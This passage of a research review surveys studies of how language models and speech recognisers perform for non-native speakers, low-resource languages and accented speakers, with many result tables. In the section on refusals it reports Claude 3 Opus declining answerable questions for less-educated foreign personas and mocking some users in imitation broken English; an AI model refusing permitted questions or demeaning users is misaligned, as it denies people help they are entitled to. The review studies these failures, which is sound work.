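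Prompts from real people show a much smaller gap. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. Each person saw an incomplete task and the answer the model should give, then wrote the missing text to match that answer. For example, a writer who saw a rating of 5 would write a glowing review of a food product. The researchers then tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B gave the intended answer.

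On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right for 94 percent of native speakers' prompts and 93 percent of non-native speakers' prompts. No other model had a gap of more than about a percentage point. On the food reviews, results were better for non-native speakers (84 percent against 77 percent with GPT-4o), partly because the model tended to rate native speakers' reviews as more positive than they were. Scores for longer texts, such as news articles, were also slightly higher overall for non-native speakers.

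Most of these writers described their English as C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale. Most of their prompts were about ten words long, which left little room for mistakes, and the researchers discarded prompts that showed a misunderstanding of the task. The one-point gap therefore applies to fluent non-native speakers, and the 15-point gap to simulated beginners. The loss for the many people in between is unknown.

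### How often medical advice flips

For some questions, a changed answer matters more than a lower score. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patients' messages, including posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and changed only details that should not affect treatment. They added typos or extra spaces, or rewrote the message in an uncertain or colourful tone. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource.

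The researchers drew three answers to each message at temperature 0.7. They also repeated the original messages and subtracted the flips that occurred anyway, a baseline most dialect studies lack. The table shows the increase over that baseline in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home flips | Advice on seeing a clinician flips | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
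|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change. The models told more patients who needed care to stay at home, but presumably sent fewer patients for care they didn't need. An audit of average accuracy would have missed this, even though telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home is usually the more dangerous error. In a second test, where the models diagnosed cases from medical exams and skin clinics, typos did lower average accuracy, by about 7 points.

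Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or less comfort with technology. These errors are a crude substitute for non-native writing, where dropped articles and unusual word order are more typical than extra spaces. All four models are also old. More recently, *Green Shielding* (2026) found that expressing urgency and anxiety, or writing in the first person, still changed models' performance on medical questions, though less than changes in content or format did.

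The flips show that advice varies with a message's wording more than chance would explain, but they don't show whether advice becomes less stable when a message contains typos. Comparing the three answers to each altered message with one another would show that.

### Telling the model who is asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short autobiography of an invented user before each question and left the question itself unchanged. The users included Alexei, who had little schooling and spent his days fishing and repairing old cars in a Russian village, and Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai. The final version of the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but the models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) date from early 2024.

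The models answered 1,000 school science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. On SciQ, Claude and Llama showed a similar but statistically weaker drop. Accuracy fell most for users who were both non-native speakers and less educated.

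Another experiment varied the user's country. The table shows accuracy for users with little formal education, averaged over one man and one woman from each country.

| Model and test | No biography | United States | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
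| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 78.5% | 80.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 43.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% |

Only Claude did much worse when a user's biography described a less-educated foreigner than when it described a less-educated American. On SciQ, GPT-4 lost 2 or 3 points for less-educated users and Llama lost 13 to 15, regardless of country. When the biographies described doctoral students, country made no significant difference for GPT-4 and almost none for Llama, but Claude was still less accurate for Iranians.

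Each group had only one or two invented people, and accuracy depended heavily on the details of their biographies. With a different biography of a less-educated Iranian, Claude's accuracy on SciQ was 69 percent instead of 80. In the same comparison, Llama's accuracy was 89 percent with no biography, but 66 percent for that user and 67 percent for a highly educated American. Irrelevant personal details can therefore lower accuracy by themselves, and two members of the same group can get answers of different quality.

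### Refusals and mockery

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also counted refusals, which they defined as replies that chose none of the options. The table shows the share of questions each model refused, averaged over both tests.

| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.6% | 0.19% | 2.0% |
| American, more educated | 3.3% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
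| American, less educated | 3.0% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.8% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.8% |

Claude refused to answer less-educated foreign users three times as often as when it was given no user biography. Its accuracy for the five Iranian and Chinese users in this group was about 11 percentage points lower on average. The refusal rate rose by 7 points, which may explain more than half of that drop.

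Refusals belong to the tail of a group's answers, because a user who gets one learns nothing about the question. Refusals and wrong answers lower accuracy equally, although they do different kinds of harm. A refusal at least warns the user to look elsewhere, and it is the right response when a model can't answer correctly. But Claude often refused questions that it could answer correctly. For example, it declined to tell one less-educated user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested returning to subjects such as fishing and folk music, but it answered the same question correctly for other users. It also refused to answer some less-educated Iranians and Russians on subjects including nuclear power, drugs and the September 11 attacks.

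The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's refusals to less-educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. If that share also holds for the less-educated foreign users alone, Claude responded to about one in 21 of their questions with such a refusal. Some mocking replies contained the right answer, so they would score the same on accuracy as respectful correct replies. For example, Claude correctly told Alexei that a diagram was a bar graph, but in imitation broken English that ended "Hope this help, my friend!"

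Some of these replies may be a product of the experiment. In several, Claude seems to have taken the biography as a role to play, explaining for example that people in its village did not worry about inflation. A user who mentioned their background during an ordinary conversation might not get such replies. The researchers ran every experiment four times but reported only overall rates, so it is unclear whether Claude refused the same questions each time or different ones. The refusals were concentrated in a few subjects, which suggests that Claude was at least somewhat more likely to refuse some questions than others.

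### Separating the writing from the writer

The non-native biographies were written in broken English, so Claude could have reacted to the personal details in them or to the way they were written. Anika Patel, for instance, introduces herself with "my English, not so perfect, yes?"

Reusens and colleagues separated the two by telling the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, sometimes deliberately giving the wrong label. The table shows Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the objective tasks.

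| Who wrote the prompt | No label | Label says native | Label says non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Non-native speakers | 87% | 87% | 63% |

The label lowered accuracy by about 25 points, while the writing made almost no difference. Part of the drop came from Sonnet answering some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, which the automatic scoring may have marked wrong even when the content was right. Those answers were still poor ones for someone who asked in English. The label hardly affected GPT-4o, so this weakness was specific to particular models.

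Unfamiliar grammar can make a request harder to interpret, while information about the user's background can change what kind of answer the model tries to give. A person who corrects their English before sending a prompt avoids the first problem, but can still face the second if the chatbot has stored their background from earlier conversations. Unfamiliar grammar can also lead to the second problem, because a model may infer a user's background from their writing. When Reusens and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess whether the writer was a native speaker before answering, the gap between native and non-native speakers on objective tasks grew from 1 point to 3.

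### Newer models answer, but leave things out

Refusals of harmless questions have become rare in newer models. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, put 60 low-risk health questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models in 4,320 versions, half in English and half in Chinese. On a scale where 1 means no deflection and 5 is the worst, every model averaged between 1.000 and 1.002, so at most ten of any model's 4,320 answers scored worse than 1. A sixth of the questions concerned gynaecology or obstetrics, an area where Claude 3 Opus had refused some users. But the prompts did not include biographies, so the test doesn't show whether the newer models would still refuse Alexei.

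All five newer models left out more key information, such as warning signs and next steps, when a question used everyday, loosely structured language instead of medical terms. The difference was small, at 0.08 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale for formal English prompts. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the gap. Plain wording is not the same as non-native English, but people writing in a second language may be less likely to know the medical terms.

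### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured how much repeated answers differ for prompts that non-native writers wrote themselves. Reusens and colleagues came closest. They used people's own prompts and ran each test three times, but they reported only how much each group's overall accuracy varied between runs, which is a poor guide to how stable individual answers are.

For non-native speakers' prompts on the objective tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93 percent, and its standard deviation over the three runs rounded to zero. There were probably about 4,000 such prompts. If the model had a 93 percent chance of answering each one correctly on each run, two runs would give different results, one right and one wrong, on 13 percent of prompts. The group's accuracy would still typically vary by only 0.4 points, which also rounds to zero. The published standard deviation is therefore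 compatible with results that never change between runs and with results that change on 13 percent of prompts.

Reusens and colleagues made the prompts public, so rerunning them could settle the question. About 13 people wrote a prompt for each task, so sending every prompt to a current model ten times would show how much of the variation comes from chance, the writer and the task, separately for native and non-native speakers. This would require about 125,000 short answers per model. The result would mostly describe people with advanced English, so a full test would also need prompts from beginners and intermediate learners.

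## Are answers less stable in low-resource languages?

Unlike the work on non-native writers, research on languages other than English includes several experiments that ask a model the same question many times. But researchers use "consistency" to mean two different things.

Agreement between repeated answers in a single language is different from agreement between answers to the same question in different languages. Suppose a model solves a maths problem ten times in English and ten times in Swahili. If it answers 18 every time in English and 20 every time in Swahili, its answers agree perfectly within each language but never across the two. If it answers 18 every time in English and six times out of ten in Swahili, its Swahili answers agree with each other less but match the English ones more often.

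Someone who writes only in Swahili encounters run-to-run variability but not inconsistency between languages, which affects people who switch between them. Differences between languages can show that users of one language get worse information, but they don't show that the answers in either language are unstable.

### Ten answers to each health question

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 2,070 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers took the questions from three English collections with answers by medical experts and machine-translated them into the other three languages. GPT-3.5 answered each question ten times in each language, at temperatures from 0 to 1.

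The researchers then measured how similar the ten answers were. Word-pair overlap is the number of two-word sequences that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct two-word sequences across both. "Take it with food" and "Take it after food" share one of five distinct sequences, so their overlap is 0.2, although the advice is nearly the same. BERTScore and sentence similarity compare meaning. The table shows the results for HealthQA, the largest collection, averaged over the temperatures.

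| Language | Word-pair overlap | BERTScore | Sentence similarity | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.348 | 0.701 | 0.976 | 131 |
| Spanish | 0.325 | 0.686 | 0.972 | 119 |
| Chinese | 0.249 | 0.637 | 0.967 | 135 |
| Hindi | 0.172 | 0.554 | 0.943 | 97 |

GPT-3.5's answers in Hindi scored lowest on all three measures of similarity. Their word-pair overlap was 50.7 percent below that of the English answers, but their sentence similarity was only 3.4 percent below. Jin and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the Hindi answers stayed fairly steady while the wording shifted.

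That conclusion depends on how one calculates the percentages. Any two answers to the same health question cover the same subject, so their sentence similarity is always high and small drops may matter. The Hindi answers were 27 percent further than the English ones from a perfect score of 1 on word pairs, but more than twice as far on sentence similarity. Neither figure measures how often the advice itself changed, which researchers would have to find by counting contradictions among the ten answers.

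Word-pair overlap also depends on the language. In a language with flexible word order and many word endings, a model can phrase the same advice in more ways, so overlap will be lower even if the content stays the same.

The gap between Hindi and English was widest at temperature 0, the setting that should produce the least variation. On LiveQA, a collection of 246 questions, word-pair overlap was 0.37 lower in Hindi than in English at temperature 0 but only 0.06 lower at temperature 1. The gap probably shrank because even the English answers rarely repeated the same phrases at temperature 1, which left little room for Hindi to be lower. English and Spanish did not differ significantly at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature may therefore make answers predictable in English and Spanish but much less so in Hindi.

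### Answers that contradict the experts

In a separate test, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare its own answers with those of the medical experts. It labelled each answer as more complete and appropriate than the expert's, less complete and appropriate, contradictory, or simply different. This test measures correctness rather than consistency across repeated answers, but the contradictions are a rough measure of tail quality.

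| Collection and label | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (1,134 questions), contradictory | 3 | 5 | 14 | 47 |
| HealthQA, fuller than the expert's answer | 1,013 | 891 | 878 | 575 |
| MedicationQA (690 questions), contradictory | 5 | 23 | 48 | 51 |
| MedicationQA, fuller than the expert's answer | 618 | 547 | 509 | 407 |
| LiveQA (246 questions), contradictory | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
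| LiveQA, fuller than the expert's answer | 226 | 213 | 212 | 142 |

On HealthQA, 0.3 percent of answers were contradictory in English, compared with 4.1 percent in Hindi. The share of answers in the best category was also lower in Hindi, at 51 percent compared with 89 percent in English, so an audit of average quality would have found a gap too. An average would have been more misleading on MedicationQA, a set of questions about drugs, because Chinese had 102 more answers in the best category than Hindi but almost as many contradictory ones.

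The counts are uncertain because they depend on GPT-3.5's labels. Medical experts reviewed 103 examples in each language and agreed with about 94 percent of the labels in English and 95 percent in Spanish, but only 78 percent in Chinese and 84 percent in Hindi. Only one expert reviewed the Hindi examples. If 16 percent of the Hindi labels are wrong, mislabelled answers could make up much of the 4 percent labelled contradictory. Faulty translations of the questions could also have produced some contradictions.

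A different test suggests that lower average scores outside English can come from a few very bad answers. The legal study by Ioannou and colleagues also included general tests, in one of which Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 200 questions about short passages in each of seven languages. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.94 in English and between 4.61 and 4.78 in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Russian, Thai and Turkish. Scores varied more in those six languages, with standard deviations of 0.83 to 1.14, compared with 0.28 in English.

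If the judge used whole numbers, the English average of 4.94 and standard deviation of 0.28 are possible only if no English answer scored 1. Russian had the highest average of the other six languages, but its figures are possible only if at least a few answers scored 1. Thai averaged 4.74, which would result if 6.5 percent of answers scored 1 and the rest scored 5. That pattern would give a standard deviation of 0.99, close to those that Ioannou and colleagues found. Users of these languages therefore seem to have received mostly excellent answers and a few useless ones, much like group B in the first section. Some of the low scores may be the judge's mistakes, because it also had to read each language.

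### Steady answers from a model that is guessing

Answers in low-resource languages are not always less stable. The same study also used XNLI, a test in which models classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about a third of the time.

Llama 3.2 3B answered 300 of these questions 30 times each in six languages. Its most common answer was right for 52 percent of the questions in English, 41 to 47 percent in Bulgarian, French, Greek and Spanish, and 34 percent in Thai. Yet its answers were more stable in Thai than in English. Of the six languages, Thai had the third-lowest entropy and the largest gap between the shares of the most common and second most common answers.

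In Thai, the model answered "follows" almost regardless of the question, so its answers were stable. It was right on nearly all the questions where "follows" was correct and wrong on most of the others, so its accuracy was about a third.

Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern on the same test. It answered 200 questions 25 times each, and its answers were least stable in Thai and Bulgarian. Thai was also its least accurate language, at 56 percent compared with 73 percent in English, while accuracy in Bulgarian was 67 percent. Its answers in French and Greek were only slightly more accurate than in Bulgarian but about as stable as in English, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in stability.

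The researchers then replaced about 15 percent of the words in each question with plausible substitutes. Gemini's accuracy fell to about the same level in all six languages, with only 4 points between the best and worst, but its stability still differed. English was the most stable, while Thai had the lowest share of runs giving the most common answer, at 67 percent on average.

Nearly equal accuracy makes these languages easier to compare, but some of the apparent stability outside Thai came from a default answer, as it had for Llama in Thai. In most of the languages Gemini had begun to answer "neither" to most questions, while in Thai it still used all three options. A study that compares stability between languages should also report how often the model gives each answer, so that readers can recognise a default.

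Answers therefore do not always become more stable as a model's competence in a language increases. A model that knows the language well usually gives the same correct answer each time. One that knows it moderately well may give varying answers, and one that hardly understands it may either vary widely or repeat a default answer. The last kind is the least reliable for users, even when its consistency score is high.

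### Newer experiments with repeated answers

Three papers from 2026 tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used real chatbot conversations to write 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. Five models, including Qwen3-14B and Magistral, answered each request ten times at temperature 1 in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili. An LLM judge scored the answers out of 5. Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili consistently scored lower than those in the other three languages.

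To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi text, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers do seem to have been worse.

The design would allow a direct comparison of run-to-run variability between languages, but the main results cover only average quality and whether it differed significantly. The significance test, which ranks a model's 1,200 answers from worst to best, allows a rough estimate for all the languages together. The published statistics imply that language accounted for 51 to 77 percent of the variation in ranks, depending on the model, and that differences between requests and between runs accounted for the rest. Most of the variation thus came from a steady disadvantage for some languages. The estimate doesn't show whether the ten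 Swahili answers to one request varied more than the ten English ones.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, measured how much answers to the same question vary. They sampled 32 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to each of 250 school maths problems in each language, and they chart the average share of answers that matched the most common one for each language. They present these shares mainly to evaluate a training method that makes answers agree across languages.

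Their table compares the original model's accuracy when scored on a single answer and on the most common of 32 answers, which helps show what kind of mistakes the model made.

| Language | Single answer | Most common of 32 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.6% | 88.4% | 9.8 |
| Chinese | 49.2% | 60.8% | 11.6 |
| Spanish | 40.2% | 58.6% | 18.4 |
| Russian | 37.4% | 48.0% | 10.6 |
| German | 60.4% | 63.2% | 2.8 |
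| Thai | 54.8% | 56.2% | 1.4 |
| Bengali | 30.0% | 31.2% | 1.2 |
| Swahili | 19.8% | 23.6% | 3.8 |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 21.2% | 3.0 |

Taking the most common of a model's answers to a problem removes errors that come from chance. If the model solves a problem four times out of ten and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer is still the most common. This method raised accuracy by 18 points in Spanish, so many of the model's mistakes there came from chance. In Bengali, it raised accuracy by about 1 point. For most of the Bengali problems the model got wrong, the right answer either came up very rarely or was less common than a wrong one.

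A Bengali speaker who retried 32 times would therefore gain almost nothing. This suggests that the model's disadvantage in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu was mostly between-question spread, with some problems it could solve and many more it couldn't. The wrong answers may still have varied between tries, because retrying also gains little when answers vary but are almost never right. Retrying helped little in German too, and with only 250 problems, differences of a few points could be chance.

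### Uncertainty about the first word

Researchers can look at the probabilities a model assigns before it writes anything, instead of sampling many answers. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked models thousands of short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

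For three of the models, the researchers calculated the entropy of the first token, which is high when many tokens could plausibly begin the answer. They also sampled 10 to 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and tested whether scatter across the groups predicted errors. The table shows results for 2,500 questions about capitals, averaged over two Mistral models and Llama 8B. The last column gives the probability that answers were more scattered for a question the model got wrong than for one it got right. At 50 percent, scatter would not help predict errors.

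| Language | Accuracy | First-token entropy | Chance that scatter identifies the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | 0.36 | 71% |
| German | 61% | 0.50 | 65% |
| Hindi | 27% | 1.01 | 58% |
| Bengali | 25% | 1.47 | 59% |
| Urdu | 24% | 1.38 | 56% |

Average first-token entropy was three to four times as high in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as in English, but this is only indirect evidence of unstable answers. Two replies can give the same answer even if one begins with "The capital" and the other with the name of the town. Replies can also share a first token but give different answers. Models split Bengali and Urdu text into smaller pieces than English, so the first token may be only a fragment of a word.

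The rise was not universal either. On questions about official languages, Llama 8B's entropy fell from 0.74 in English to 0.36 in Hindi, even though its accuracy also fell, from 70 percent to 44 percent. Like the smaller Llama model in Thai, it seems to have been more certain in the language where it was less accurate.

The last column matters to users who check a doubtful answer by asking again. In English, disagreement between answers was a moderately good sign that the model was wrong. In Urdu, it was only slightly better than chance, so a user who asked twice and got the same capital would have less reason to trust it than an English user would. On questions about official languages, however, disagreement was almost as informative in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as in English.

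Marking errors may explain part of the difference on questions about capitals. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected name, spelled as expected. In samples they checked by hand, this rule correctly marked 90 percent of the English answers about capitals but only 80 to 82 percent of those in other languages. The errors often occurred because a place name has several spellings. A model that consistently gave the right name in a different spelling would be marked wrong every time.

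Datta and colleagues report how well variation among repeated answers detected errors in each language, but not how much the answers varied, so their reported results cannot be used to compare stability across languages.

### Do answers in other languages match the English ones?

*Found in Translation* (2025) is the most extensive of these studies on the other meaning of consistency, whether a model gives the same answer in different languages. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, 150 factual questions in English and 30 other languages. They then translated the non-English answers into English and compared them with the same model's English answers.

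The comparison has three steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. It calculates what share of the claims in the translated answer the English answer supports, and what share of the English claims the translated answer supports.
3. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is low if either one is low.

The second share is necessary because a short, vague answer may contain nothing that the English answer contradicts. Suppose the English answer makes three claims and the Hindi answer repeats two of them and adds nothing. The English answer supports both Hindi claims, but the Hindi answer supports only two of the three English claims, so the score is 0.8.

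In one example, Llama 3.1 8B explained Mendel's three laws of inheritance in 365 words in English. Its Hindi answer, which was 85 words when translated into English, gave only two laws, labelled them the second and third, and described them incorrectly.

Agreement with English answers was generally low, and lower still for certain language families and scripts. It was also usually lower for languages that were not in a model's training data. Answers from the stronger commercial models matched their English answers more often than those from the open models did. The researchers also checked whether replies to people seeking emotional support expressed warmth, showed understanding and asked about the person's feelings. The replies often differed between languages on these points too.

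Translation errors explain only a small part of this. When Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, the results scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against the originals. But this check compares each answer with its own back-translation, so it doesn't measure how well two separate English answers to the same question would agree. That baseline is also missing for flip rates.

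An answer can also differ from the English one for good reason. The right emergency number for someone who asks in Hindi may differ from the right one for someone who asks in English. When Jain and Chopra translated all their models' advice into English, an LLM judge could still usually match it to the culture associated with the original language, although the requests contained no cultural details. Some of that adaptation may be useful, but some may rest on a wrong guess about the user, since many Hindi speakers, for example, live outside India.

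The language of a question can affect a model's factual accuracy as well as its advice. Qwen3-14B answered more than 750 questions in six languages about the customs of 29 regions, and its accuracy differed significantly between languages. For comparison, the researchers added random strings of characters that did not change the questions' meaning. Accuracy did not differ significantly between strings, so the effect of language was more than general sensitivity to the prompt.

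### Replies in the wrong language

A model can fail its user completely by answering in a language they cannot read. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so they wrote instructions in each language telling the models not to. Accuracy scores that depend on such instructions may overstate how accurate the models are for ordinary users, who seldom add them.

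Jin and colleagues measured the problem in MedAlpaca, a 30-billion-parameter medical model based on the first Llama. They used software to identify the language of every sentence in its answers.

| Language of the question | Sentences in that language, temperature 0 | Sentences in that language, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Spanish | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Chinese | 79.6% | 70.5% |
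| Hindi | 81.5% | 55.4% |

Spanish fared worst, although it has far more training text than Hindi. Replies in the wrong language therefore also affect higher-resource languages. The percentages are averages over sentences, so they don't show whether a Hindi speaker would get some answers entirely in Hindi and others entirely in English, or a mixture within each answer.

MedAlpaca's results also show that a similarity score can be very misleading. On LiveQA, the word-pair overlap between its repeated answers was 0.50 in English, 0.51 in Spanish and 0.49 in Hindi, so by this measure it was almost equally consistent in the three languages and much more consistent than GPT-3.5. But on HealthQA, 65 percent of its Spanish answers and 74 percent of its Hindi answers had nothing in common with the expert's answer, compared with 28 percent in English. Jin and colleagues attribute this to replies in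 the wrong language and to meaningless text that repeated the same words.

Newer, more accurate models can still answer in the wrong language. When Ioannou and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Swiss law exam questions in English, it occasionally answered in German despite an explicit instruction to use English, probably because the questions contained German legal terms. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is older and less accurate, never did this in their tests.

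## Which users meet the severe failures of speech systems and AI agents?

Voice assistants and AI agents work in several steps, so they have more chances to make a mistake than a chatbot that answers a single question. A voice assistant has to turn speech into text before it can interpret the request, and an AI agent may look up an order, check the shop's rules and then change a delivery. A misheard word or misread request early on can make every later step wrong.

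If a system succeeds at each step with probability s, it completes n steps with probability sⁿ, so small differences in reliability grow with the number of steps.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A gap of 3 percentage points per step becomes 22 points over ten steps. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a failure, so an agent that corrects its mistakes will do better.

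These success rates don't show whether the failures are erratic. If each step fails by chance, two attempts at the same ten-step task end differently 48 percent of the time when each step has a 95 percent success rate, and 30 percent of the time when each has a 98 percent success rate. If the system instead always fails on certain words or phrasings, the same tasks fail on every attempt, and the overall success rate can still be 60 percent.

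### Speech that programs could not transcribe

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial programs on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender.

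| Measure | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average word error rate, all five programs | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft, the most accurate program | 27% | 15% |
| Apple, the least accurate program | 45% | 23% |
| Clips with an error rate above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |

The average error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers, but clips with an error rate above 50 percent, whose transcripts are probably useless, were 14 times as common. Much of this difference follows from the difference in averages. If error rates in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, raising the average from 19 to 35 percent would raise the share of such clips from 1.6 to about 15 percent. The actual share for Black speakers was about 23 percent, which suggests that error rates also varied more among their clips.

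Some of that variation came from differences between speakers. The error rate was 41 percent for Black men and 30 percent for Black women. The median clip had an error rate of 38 percent in Princeville, North Carolina, and 20 percent in Rochester, New York, close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento. In a sample of clips, the Princeville speakers used the most features of African American English (AAE) and the Rochester speakers the fewest. The gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases, which suggests that pronunciation mattered more than grammar.

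Each clip's figure is an average over the five programs, so a chance failure by one program would have little effect. A clip with an average above 50 percent was probably hard for most of them, which suggests consistently poor recognition more than erratic recognition. Confirming this would require having the same program transcribe each clip several times.

The recordings of Black and white speakers also came from different collections, so audio quality may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Rochester and Princeville clips came from the same collection.

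### What later tests of speech recognition found

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 tests of speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. The recordings were of people reading word lists under consistent conditions. The average error rate was 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers, although IBM's program showed no gap. Each group had only four speakers.

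Real conversations are harder to transcribe. In *Decoding disparities*, a study of nurses' home visits, the error rate of Amazon's general transcription program ranged from 12 to 95 percent. The median error rate was 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of medical uses.

Newer models make far fewer errors, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. Their lowest rate was 8.5 percent, with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but that model's rate for white speakers was 2.8 percent, a wider relative gap than in 2020. If word errors were independent, a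 ten-word request would be transcribed correctly 75 percent of the time for white speakers and 41 percent for Black speakers. Real errors tend to cluster, so both percentages are probably higher.

The same study found a severe failure that appeared in larger versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The table shows the errors of three versions on 511 recordings of people with Indian accents.

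| Version of Whisper | Words replaced | Words added | Total word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.9% | 3.2% | 17.6% |
| Medium | 10.0% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Large-v3 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 19.0% |

The largest version, large-v3, misheard the fewest words but added the most that nobody had said. About 43 percent of the added words came from loops that repeated a phrase such as "the 1st day of". Another 9 percent changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A loop can add dozens of words to one transcript, so these failures probably ruined a minority of the recordings. For speakers with US accents, large-v3's rate of added words was only 1 percent. All five newer models, which include a full language model, stayed below 3.1 percent on the Indian-accented recordings.

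Tests on clean audio can also hide gaps between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate rose to 4.2 times its former level for African accents and barely changed for Canadian ones. Moderate background noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian accents, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. The researchers ran each model once per condition, so their results don't show whose transcripts would change on a second run.

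Some newer assistants process speech directly instead of transcribing it first. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), one of these, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, correctly answered 93.8 percent of spoken comprehension questions asked in General American voices and 88.1 percent of those asked in Mandarin-accented voices, so its error rate nearly doubled. The voices were synthetic, and these averages don't separate erratic answers from consistently wrong ones.

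### Sentences that nobody said

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied text that Whisper invents. They used 13,140 interview recordings, each about a sentence long. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others had no speech impairment. The researchers ran each recording through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for passages that differed between the runs. For example, when a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl in one run and an instruction to use an egg wash in the other.

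Whisper invented text in at least one run for 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as descriptions of violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, imitations of a broadcaster, or fake web addresses. In one case, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

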